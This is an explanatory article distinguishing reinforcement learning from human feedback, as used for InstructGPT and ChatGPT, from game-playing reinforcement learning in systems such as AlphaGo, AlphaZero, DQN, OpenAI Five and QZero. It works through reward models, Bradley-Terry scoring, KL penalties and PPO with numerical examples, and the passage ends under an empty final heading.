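# Which AI systems were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how the method differs from game-playing reinforcement learning

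## What a claim about a system's training says

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system is trained further to raise the score those predictions give it. Game-playing reinforcement learning also trains a system to raise a score, but the score comes from the rules or the game program, as a win, a loss or a number of points. The ChatGPT that launched in November 2022 was trained with RLHF, unlike AlphaGo, the Go program with which Google DeepMind beat a professional player in 2015.

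The two methods are easy to confuse. Both are forms of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes its own attempts and an algorithm changes it so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. AlphaGo and ChatGPT also both learned from people. AlphaGo imitated the moves of human players before it played against itself, and ChatGPT imitated conversations that people had written. Saying that a system "used reinforcement learning" or "learned from humans" therefore doesn't identify which method was used. A claim that a system was trained with RLHF is narrower because it concerns the source of the reward, which is the number the training algorithm uses to score an attempt.

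### One question through the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has about 405 billion of them. Training means changing the weights, and training methods differ in what determines the change.

In RL, the model is usually called a "policy". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as whatever specifies how to select an action in a given state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In Go, s is the board position and a is a legal move. In a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one.

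Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and shows how each continues it. Llama 3.1 405B Base has had only pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. It correctly begins with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. This is consistent with its pretraining, since many web pages ramble in the same way. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

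Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) partly fixes this. Someone writes the answer the model should have given, such as "George W. Bush", and the developer trains the model on thousands of these question-answer pairs. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on different text. It learns to answer the question and then stop. But it is still imitating, and SFT doesn't require anyone to grade the model's own answers.

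RL starts from the model's own answers. Suppose the model answers the question four times: once with Bush's name and his years in office, once with Bush's name and a page of calendar trivia, once with Bill Clinton, and once with a refusal. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to assign rewards, but nobody has to write an example answer.

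A short program could compute the reward by returning 1 if the text contains "George W. Bush" and 0 otherwise. The page of trivia and the crisp answer would then get the same score. Alternatively, the developer could show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a separate reward model to predict their choices. If people disliked the trivia and the reward model learned this, the crisp answer would score higher. The RL algorithm can be the same in both cases, but only the second is RLHF, because its reward is a prediction of which answers people prefer.

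Lambert's other model is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further in several stages. It replies to the prompt in two sentences that give Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

### Demonstrations, judgements and written rules

Human work goes into all of these stages, and accounts of AI often fail to distinguish between its different forms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to teach a robot a task such as scrambling an egg. A person could write a reward function, a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score, but it is unclear what formula would measure how well an egg is scrambled. A person could demonstrate the task for the robot to copy, but this works badly when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Or a person could watch what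 the robot does and give feedback on it. Only this third option is human feedback in the sense of RLHF.

A person demonstrating a task has to be able to do it, whereas a person judging it only has to recognise when it has been done well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems which learn from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

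A developer can train a system on a large amount of human data without collecting any human judgements of its output. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's first network was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a human expert had played in each. All of this data was demonstration, since nobody asked the players to judge AlphaGo's moves.

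The same people may both write example answers for a language model and rank answers that models have written. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which are close relatives of ChatGPT. The contractors' work went into separate datasets, one of answers they wrote themselves, covering about 13,000 prompts, and one of their rankings of model-written answers, covering 33,000. Readers therefore can't tell from a news story that a company paid contractors to "train the AI" whether the contractors wrote answers, ranked them or did both. The two kinds of work are used in different stages of training.

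Judgements can be roughly told apart from demonstrations and rules because they require an existing output, whereas a person can write a demonstration or a rule before the system has produced anything. The distinction is rough because models sometimes help with demonstrations too. OpenAI (2022), in its launch post for ChatGPT, described trainers who wrote both sides of example conversations and could consult model-written suggestions. Those conversations still count as demonstrations, since OpenAI used the finished text for the model to imitate.

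Written rules cause a different confusion, because they plainly reflect a person's wishes. Lambert describes a thermostat that learns by RL and earns a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. A person chose that target, but the thermostat can then make a million attempts without anyone judging them. The rules of Go work the same way. The program that looks for Bush's name does too, since a person decided in advance what the right answer was and the program applies that decision to every answer.

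Sources differ on what counts as RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues also include corrections, advice on which action to take and comments in ordinary language, and they say the boundaries reflect their own interpretation of current usage. Lambert says the name has become a colloquial label for several overlapping approaches. In his own book, for example, he describes an answer as "post-RLHF" when it comes from a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model whose name ends in "DPO". DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or an RL loop.

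Used loosely, "RLHF" covers training both with and without RL, so the term is little help in classifying systems, though the loose usage does little harm in conversation. In the narrow sense, RLHF is RL whose reward comes from human judgements of the system's own outputs, and a reader can check each part of that definition against a developer's account.

### The questions that settle a case

For most systems, five questions, asked in this order, are enough to tell whether RLHF was used. The first is which version of the system is meant, because the other four have no definite answer without it. A "no" to the second or fourth rules out RLHF.

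1. Which version of the system does the claim concern? Product names outlast the models behind them. OpenAI has since put a notice above its ChatGPT launch post that the product "has evolved substantially since then". InstructGPT is a worse trap. Ouyang and colleagues mention earlier models of that name, already available to customers, which had learned from demonstrations alone, so "InstructGPT used RLHF" is true of the models in their paper and false of those predecessors.

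2. Did the developer use RL on it at all? Pretraining is not RL, and neither is SFT, however many people wrote the examples. For a model that has had only those two, the inquiry can stop here.

3. What computed the reward? It may have been the game program, a script that checks answers, a reward model or another AI model acting as judge. The name of the RL algorithm does not help, since developers have used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind ChatGPT, on games as well.

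4. Did that reward come from human judgements of the system's own outputs? This means tracing the reward back to its data. In the RL stage of InstructGPT the 31,000 prompts carried no human labels, and the reward model did all the scoring; the people had done their ranking earlier. The answer is still yes. The reverse also happens, when a developer fits a reward model to the verdicts of another AI model. "Own outputs" needs a little slack as well, because most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers compared came from the model as it stood after SFT, before RL had changed it.

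5. Which document is the evidence? A developer's paper or launch post, written about the version in question, is worth more than any later retelling. Sometimes no such document exists. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of their training, and for those systems "not disclosed" is a proper answer to the third question or the fourth.

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was trained with RL, but not RLHF. According to the paper by Silver and colleagues, who built it, its reward in self-play (games against a copy of itself) was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rules of Go determine who wins, so the reward didn't depend on human judgment.

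OpenAI stated in its launch post that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the version of ChatGPT it launched in November 2022. It first trained reward models on its trainers' rankings of model-written replies, then used those models to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Several methods in one system

Both verdicts apply to only one stage of a system's training. AlphaGo's policy learned to imitate human moves before it played against itself, and ChatGPT went through pretraining and SFT before a reward model scored its outputs. By 2026, Lambert writes, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and a developer may train several specialised models and merge their weights. It is therefore safer to say that a developer used RLHF on a system, among other methods, than to call it an RLHF model. The questions work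 best when a reader asks them about each stage separately.

The published recipe for Tülu 3 begins with SFT on about a million examples, most of them synthetic and generated by other models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Next comes training on about a million preference pairs, then a small run of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on some 10,000 prompts, in which a program checks the answers. If the preference stage used DPO, as the name of the 70-billion-parameter model indicates, then the only RL in the recipe is the final run, and its reward came from the checking program. That version of Tülu 3 is then not an RLHF system in the narrow sense, although Lambert lists Tülu 3 among the models that used RLHF.

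A single training stage can also mix rewards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a round of reinforcement learning that combined rewards for solving problems with checkable answers and scores from reward models for general preferences. The question of whose preferences were learned applies only to the reward models.

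## How game-playing systems learn

Games suit reinforcement learning because their rules already provide a score. The hard part is using one number at the end of a game of Go to adjust the weights that produced each of the 150 or so moves before it.

### From a result to a change in the weights

An RL algorithm represents a game of Go as a sequence of board positions (states) and moves (actions). After each move, the program receives a reward and a new position. One complete game is an "episode". In Go the reward is zero until the last move, whereas many video games award points throughout.

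The aim is to raise the sum of the rewards over the episode, which is the "return". Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, use the standard definition:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a win 100 moves away is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one. Liu and Wang set γ to 1 for QZero, their Go program, so a win counts in full no matter how far away it is. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the return from every move is the result of the game.

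The policy gradient is one of the simplest ways to learn from that result. The program plays a game, picking each move at random according to its policy's probabilities. The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Then, for every move a that it made in a position s, the algorithm changes the weights θ like this:

Δθ ∝ z · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

The derivative gives the direction to change the weights to make move a more likely in position s. The weights move in that direction if the derivative is multiplied by +1, and in the opposite direction if it is multiplied by −1.

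Suppose that in some position the policy plays a quiet move with probability 60% and an attack with probability 40%, and that in this game it attacks. The policy computes those probabilities from two scores, one per move, and the algorithm adjusts the scores with a step size of 0.5 (real steps are much smaller). If the program goes on to win, the probability of attacking in that position rises from 40% to about 55%. If it loses, the probability falls to about 27%. The algorithm does the same for every other move the program made in that game, using the same z, and no one judges whether the attack itself was a good idea.

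This method is crude because it makes a blunder more likely if the program happened to win the game, and a brilliant move less likely if it lost. It works only on average, over many games. If a certain blunder leads to defeat 70% of the time, its average z is −0.4, and the updates eventually make it less likely.

A common refinement subtracts a baseline v(s), an estimate of the result from that position, so the multiplier becomes z − v(s). If v(s) is +0.8, a win gives a multiplier of +0.2 and a loss gives −1.8. Silver and colleagues added such a baseline on a second pass through AlphaGo's training and report that it helped a little.

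### AlphaGo, stage by stage

AlphaGo's training began with imitating human moves. DeepMind took about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the server's scale. It held back a million positions for testing and spent about three weeks training a 13-layer network on the rest, using 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On the test positions, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

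The formula for this stage is the policy gradient with z taken out:

Δθ ∝ ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

Here *a* is the move the human played. The update raises the probability of every human move, including those of players who went on to lose. The games therefore count as demonstrations rather than feedback, since the update does not use their results.

DeepMind then used self-play to train a second network, which started with a copy of the imitation network's weights. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against only the latest version risked producing a policy that beat that opponent and few others. After each game, the policy-gradient update described above adjusted the weights. This stage took one day on 50 GPUs and covered 10,000 batches of 128 games, or about 1.3 million games.

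The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move, while AlphaGo's network did not look ahead. Earlier networks trained only on human moves had won 11% of their games against Pachi.

The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on the results of human games. The average squared error was 0.19 on positions the network had trained on and 0.37 on new ones, a sign that it had memorised games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so they make poor separate examples. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game the program played against itself, and trained the network on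 those for a week. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. This is supervised learning, with the results of the self-play games as labels.

The last component, Monte Carlo tree search, runs only while AlphaGo is playing and changes no weights. It explores continuations by running many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation adds two numbers for every legal move and follows the move with the highest total. The first number is Q, the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The second is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that a policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A promising but untried move therefore gets a large bonus, which shrinks to a tenth of its size after nine visits.

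When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of that position with the result of a "rollout", a very fast game played to the end by a small policy that had also learned from human games. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most.

The move suggestions P came from the imitation network, even though the self-play network, trained with RL, was the stronger player by itself. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a varied set of good moves while RL concentrates on the single best one. In AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, RL therefore affected play through the value network, which had learned from games the self-play network finished, rather than through the move suggestions.

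Elo ratings roughly show what each part contributed. A lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of the time. The imitation network alone, with no search, rated 1,517. Search with the value network but no rollouts reached 2,177, and search with rollouts but no value network reached 2,416. The full program rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 when running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The multi-machine version beat Fan Hui 5–0 in the formal match, though he won two of their five informal games, which had faster time limits.

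### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

The AlphaGo that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks but was trained in much the same way. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random weights and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the system also dropped the rollouts, merged the policy and value networks into one, and discarded hand-built inputs such as a check for a common capturing sequence. The network's input was the stones on the board and their history.

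Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, describe the program as becoming its own teacher. In practice the teaching comes from the search, which AlphaGo Zero runs during training as well as during play. For every position in a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by its current network. The outcome is a probability m(a) for each move, based on how often the search tried it, and these probabilities usually favour stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p(a) do. The program plays from m, finishes the game and gets the result z from the rules. Training then changes the weights to reduce

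(z − v)² − Σ m(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in v, the network's prediction of the result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, and the third penalises large weights. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The game's result, z, trains the value estimate, which guides the search that the network then learns to imitate. This is no longer the policy gradient, because z does not scale the update for each move. The reward still comes from the result of the game, as in AlphaGo.

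After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network reached a rating of 5,185 after training for 40 days on 29 million games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games, which allows a cleaner comparison between imitation and self-play. The imitating network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' point that imitators struggle to outperform their demonstrators.

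The name "AlphaGo" covers both systems that learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero, which did not. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games and kept the hand-built inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) disputes the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaGo Zero had the rules and a suitable representation of the board from the start, and most of its seventeen authors, including Fan Hui, knew Go well. They presumably drew on that knowledge when choosing which kind of search to include. The complaint about the title seems fair, and Silver and colleagues list what they built in: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting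 a position changes nothing. But the complaint doesn't affect the classification, because using knowledge of Go to choose a network design does not involve judging the program's moves.

AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) stopped using rotations and reflections, because a chess position has no such symmetry. They added a reward of 0 for a draw. They also updated a single network continuously, instead of holding a 400-game trial before a new network could replace the old one.

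DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, using 5,000 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) to play the games and 64 to train the network. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

### Other games, other rewards

Games can supply rewards other than a win or a loss. DQN, or deep Q-network, learned seven Atari games using the points on the screen as its reward. It used Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. After each action, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN then mostly chose the action with the highest estimate. During training it also took random actions, so that it would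 try some that currently had low estimates. All its actions were random at first, and 10% were after a million frames.

The only change DeepMind's researchers made to the score in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) was to count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work on games with very different scoring. As a result, their program, DQN, couldn't tell a large gain from a small one. The researchers chose this reward rule, but it applied to all scores alike and didn't involve anyone judging how DQN played. Christiano and colleagues later trained Atari agents on people's preferences instead, so you can't tell which method a system used from the game alone.

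OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Its designers went much further in shaping the reward. A team makes many decisions before anyone wins, so a reward for winning alone would be very sparse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a reward that also covered events such as characters dying and resources being collected. The designers subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so if one side earned 3 and the other 2, the first received +1 and the second −1.

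The researchers wrote this reward at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only small changes afterwards. It therefore contains plenty of human opinion about good play. It still isn't RLHF, because the game program computed the reward from a written rule, and nobody compared or rated the system's matches to produce it. The researchers used PPO, the first algorithm they tried that showed any progress. PPO was later used to train ChatGPT too.

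AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned by imitating recorded human matches. These served as demonstrations, as the KGS games did for the first AlphaGo. AlphaStar then trained with RL in a league, a population of agents that played one another, including some whose role was to expose weaknesses in the others.

Meta's Cicero is easier to misclassify because it contains a language model and was also trained with RL. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language before moving. RL was used to improve its choice of moves, optimising results in the game while keeping play close to what a person might do. The dialogue model learned by imitating messages from human games, and people did not rate Cicero's messages to supply a reward.

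Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked ahead, as AlphaGo does, but it was not an RL system because it didn't learn to evaluate positions by playing games and receiving rewards. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes its design as a search function combined with an evaluation function, which scores each position. Silver and colleagues explain that chess programs of this type rely on features that grandmasters helped devise, with carefully tuned weights.

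The table classifies the systems by four criteria. Its entries for AlphaStar and Cicero are based on common descriptions, so they are worth checking against the developers' papers before anyone relies on them.

| System | Human data used in training | Source of reward | Learning algorithm | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui version) | About 30 million positions, imitated | Win or loss | Imitation, then policy gradient | During play |
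| AlphaGo Zero | None | Win or loss | Imitation of its own search, plus prediction of the winner | In training and play |
| AlphaZero | None | Win, draw or loss | As AlphaGo Zero | In training and play |
| DQN | None | Game score, cut to +1, 0 or −1 | Q-learning | None |
| OpenAI Five | None imitated; designers' knowledge in the reward | Winning plus events in the game | PPO with self-play | None |
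| AlphaStar | Match replays, imitated | Mainly the match result | Imitation, then RL in a league | None |
| Cicero | Games and messages, imitated | Results in the game, for moves only | Imitation, plus self-play RL for moves | Planning during play |
| Deep Blue | Experts' knowledge in the evaluation function | None | No RL | During play |
| QZero | None | Win or loss, adjusted for the margin | Q-learning with self-play | None |

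### QZero and Go without search

Until recently, the strong Go programs that learned by RL all depended on search, which means simulating future positions to choose a move. QZero, which Liu and Wang of the Chinese company NetEase published in January 2026, trains without search. It plays against itself, stores its moves in a memory that at first held 300 million of them, and repeatedly updates its Q estimates using random batches from that memory.

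Because the next position in Go belongs to the opponent, QZero subtracts its value where DQN would add it:

target for Q(s, a) = r − γV(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the next position s′ to the player whose turn it is, plus a small bonus for keeping the choice of moves varied. Training this way is difficult because every target depends on the network's other estimates, which are meaningless at the start. In Liu and Wang's three attempts to do so from scratch, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. They then added an initial training phase in which the network learned from the final results of games, and all three attempts with it succeeded.

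Liu and Wang's reward also includes a term for the margin of victory. A win by half a point earns about 5.4 and a win by 30.5 points earns about 8, while losses by those margins earn the same amounts with a negative sign. They wanted the program to keep trying to gain points in games that were already decided, which earlier Go programs often failed to do. Like OpenAI Five's reward, this one reflects its designers' preferences, though the program computes it from the final board.

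The training ran for five months on a single machine with seven consumer graphics cards, one playing games and six updating the network. Liu and Wang spent the first two months adjusting the settings. The program was still improving when they tested it against people on an online Go platform, where it settled at 5 dan on a scale that goes up to 9 dan. It did no search in those games either.

Liu and Wang call QZero comparable to AlphaGo. They estimate QZero's Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100 and give AlphaGo without search about 2,200, citing the 2016 paper. But that paper rates the imitation network without search at 1,517. The self-play network beat the imitation network in just over 80% of games, which would put the self-play network at around 1,750. The paper's closest figures to 2,200 are 2,203 and 2,181. Both are for versions that used search, one limited to a single search thread and the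 other to a single GPU, so Liu and Wang may have taken a figure for the wrong version.

If so, the mistake understates QZero's relative strength, and its network may be stronger than AlphaGo's were without search. It is far weaker than the full AlphaGo program that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,140. Because one set of ratings comes from an online platform and the other from DeepMind's internal tournament, even a gap of a few hundred points between them may not mean much.

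## How RLHF trains a language model

No rule determines which of two replies to a customer is better, the way the rules of Go determine who won a game, so in RLHF developers have to build a score from people's opinions before reinforcement learning can begin. OpenAI published the best-known method for doing this in March 2022, in its paper on the InstructGPT models, which it had made from its earlier language model GPT-3.

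Ouyang and colleagues applied a method from earlier research on summarising text and continuing it in a given style to almost anything users asked for. Lambert describes it as the accepted method around the time ChatGPT came out. Training methods have grown since then, so InstructGPT's figures document the method's origins but are a poor guide to the size of current training runs. They also apply only to the models in the paper, not to others that OpenAI offered under the same name.

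The recipe has three steps, and people did different work in each.

| Step | Prompts | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Wrote an answer to each | A model that follows instructions |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Ranked 4 to 9 model-written answers to each | A model that scores answers |
| RL with PPO | About 31,000 | Nothing | InstructGPT |

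### Step one: imitation

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of their ability to spot harmful text and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups.

The contractors had to write many of the prompts as well as the answers, because OpenAI had few examples of the requests it wanted a model to handle. GPT-3 only continues text, so its users rarely typed plain instructions. Once OpenAI had a first model that followed instructions, it collected more prompts from people trying that model on the Playground, a web page where OpenAI notified users that it might train on their data. It took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information.

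About 46% of the user prompts in the reward-model dataset were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story about a bear at the beach. Another 12% were open questions, and 11% were requests for ideas. Only 8% were chat, even though the method later became famous for its use in chatbots.

OpenAI then trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights) to imitate the contractors' answers. After one pass through the data, the models began to get worse at predicting answers they had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for 16 passes, because people preferred the answers of the models with more training. How well a model predicts a contractor's exact words is evidently a poor measure of whether people will like its answers, and the second step replaces it with a better measure.

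### Step two: from rankings to a score

For each of the 33,000 prompts in this step, a contractor ranked four to nine answers written by OpenAI's models. Ranking is efficient because ordering four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine gives 36. The dataset therefore held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second group, whose rankings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a varied task, and note that researchers ranking summaries in an earlier project agreed about 73% of the time. Still, a different contractor would have judged roughly one comparison in four differently.

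OpenAI's instructions to contractors also shaped the rankings. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned the preferences of a few dozen people following one set of instructions, and the paper does not claim that it captured human values in general.

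To turn rankings into a score, OpenAI used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. As Lambert explains, it assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of answer A is e raised to the power of its score r_A, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B)

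Dividing the top and bottom by e^r_A gives the form that most papers use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and it shifted the scores so that the answers the contractors had written averaged 0.

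The reward model is itself a language model. OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, and if the labeller chose B, it is −log(0.27), or about 1.31. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. The pairs that the model gets wrong change it most, because the gradient with respect to the difference between the scores has a size of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

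The pairs from a single prompt overlap. In a ranking of nine answers, for example, each answer appears in eight pairs. So when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also took less computation because the model had to read each answer only once.

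To check whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of contractors in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. One contractor's choice predicts another's about as well. But a model that always picked the majority's favourite could perhaps reach 84%, if the disagreements were spread evenly over the pairs. So the reward model was useful, but it probably made many avoidable errors.

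The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single strength and treats disagreement between labellers as noise, a limitation that more data wouldn't remove. If half the labellers love blunt answers and the other half hate them, a blunt answer and a gentle one get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell the two apart.

### Step three: reinforcement learning against the score

The third step starts with a copy of the SFT model, which becomes the policy. In each episode, the policy answers one prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes on its 31,000 prompts, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times.

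Raising the score is only part of the goal. The reward model learned from answers that mostly came from SFT models, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's answers grow less like those. Training therefore also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π wrote, r is the reward model's score and E is an average over many prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the SFT model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log-probability ratio

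log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The log ratio is 0 for an answer that both models are equally likely to write, and it grows as the policy becomes more likely to write an answer that the SFT model would rarely produce. β controls how strongly training penalises this drift.

OpenAI set β to 0.02. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.5 and another a score of 1.2, and their log-probability ratios are 40 and 10. After the penalty, the first answer's reward is 1.5 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.7 and the second's is 1.2 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.0, so the second has the higher reward despite its lower score from the reward model. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the policy makes each token of the first about 22% more likely, on average, than the SFT model does, compared with 5% for the second.

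With β at 0.01 the two answers would tie at 1.1, and with no penalty the first would win. OpenAI tried values from 0 to 2. People gave poor ratings to the models at both extremes, and values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

The program applies the penalty at every token but the score only once, when the answer is complete. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Its reward model produces a number after every token, and for one short summary those numbers ranged from about −7 to 0.24 before the final one. The program used only the final number, 0.65, which the model produced at the marker that ends the text.

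Even with the penalty, RL left the models worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing some of the original pretraining into RL, so that the policy was also trained to predict the next token in web text. This worked better than raising β, though GPT-3 remained ahead on some of the tests. In the paper, "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained this way.

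### PPO and its replacements

OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO to convert the rewards into changes in the weights. PPO builds on the policy gradient that trained AlphaGo in self-play, and multiplies each update by an "advantage", the reward minus a baseline. A value model, another large network, provides the baseline by estimating at each token how much reward is still to come.

PPO also limits how much the policy can gain by changing in response to a single batch of answers. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 10% when it wrote the answer. With OpenAI's setting, raising that probability above 12% brings no further benefit if the token turned out well, and neither does lowering it below 8% if the token turned out badly. This limit resets with every batch, so the policy could still move far from the SFT model in small steps. The KL penalty discourages this because it always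 measures the distance from the SFT model.

A PPO run takes a lot of memory because it needs the policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the penalty, the reward model and the value model. Many developers have since moved to algorithms that don't use a value model, as Lambert recounts. These include variants of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is especially popular for training models to reason.

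GRPO has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, subtracting the average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4. The usual version then divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards. One common REINFORCE variant compares each answer with the average of the others, so the first answer's advantage would be about +0.67. Both algorithms can use rewards from a reward model or from a program that checks answers.

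### When people are involved

The method is affordable because people rank only a sample of answers, before RL begins. During RL, the reward model scores every answer, and it can score hundreds of thousands far faster than 40 contractors could.

A developer can repeat the process by having people rank the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model on those rankings and running RL again. OpenAI did this to a limited extent for InstructGPT.

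In the basic recipe, as Lambert describes it, the developer releases the model to users after RLHF is done. An ordinary user's chat with the released model doesn't change its weights during the chat. A user who points out a mistake may well get a better reply, because the correction is now part of the text the model is continuing, but the next user talks to the same model.

What users type can still affect a later model if the developer collects it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected prompts that users of an earlier model had typed into the Playground, paid contractors to write or rank answers to some of them, and trained new models on the results.

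### The small model that beat the large one

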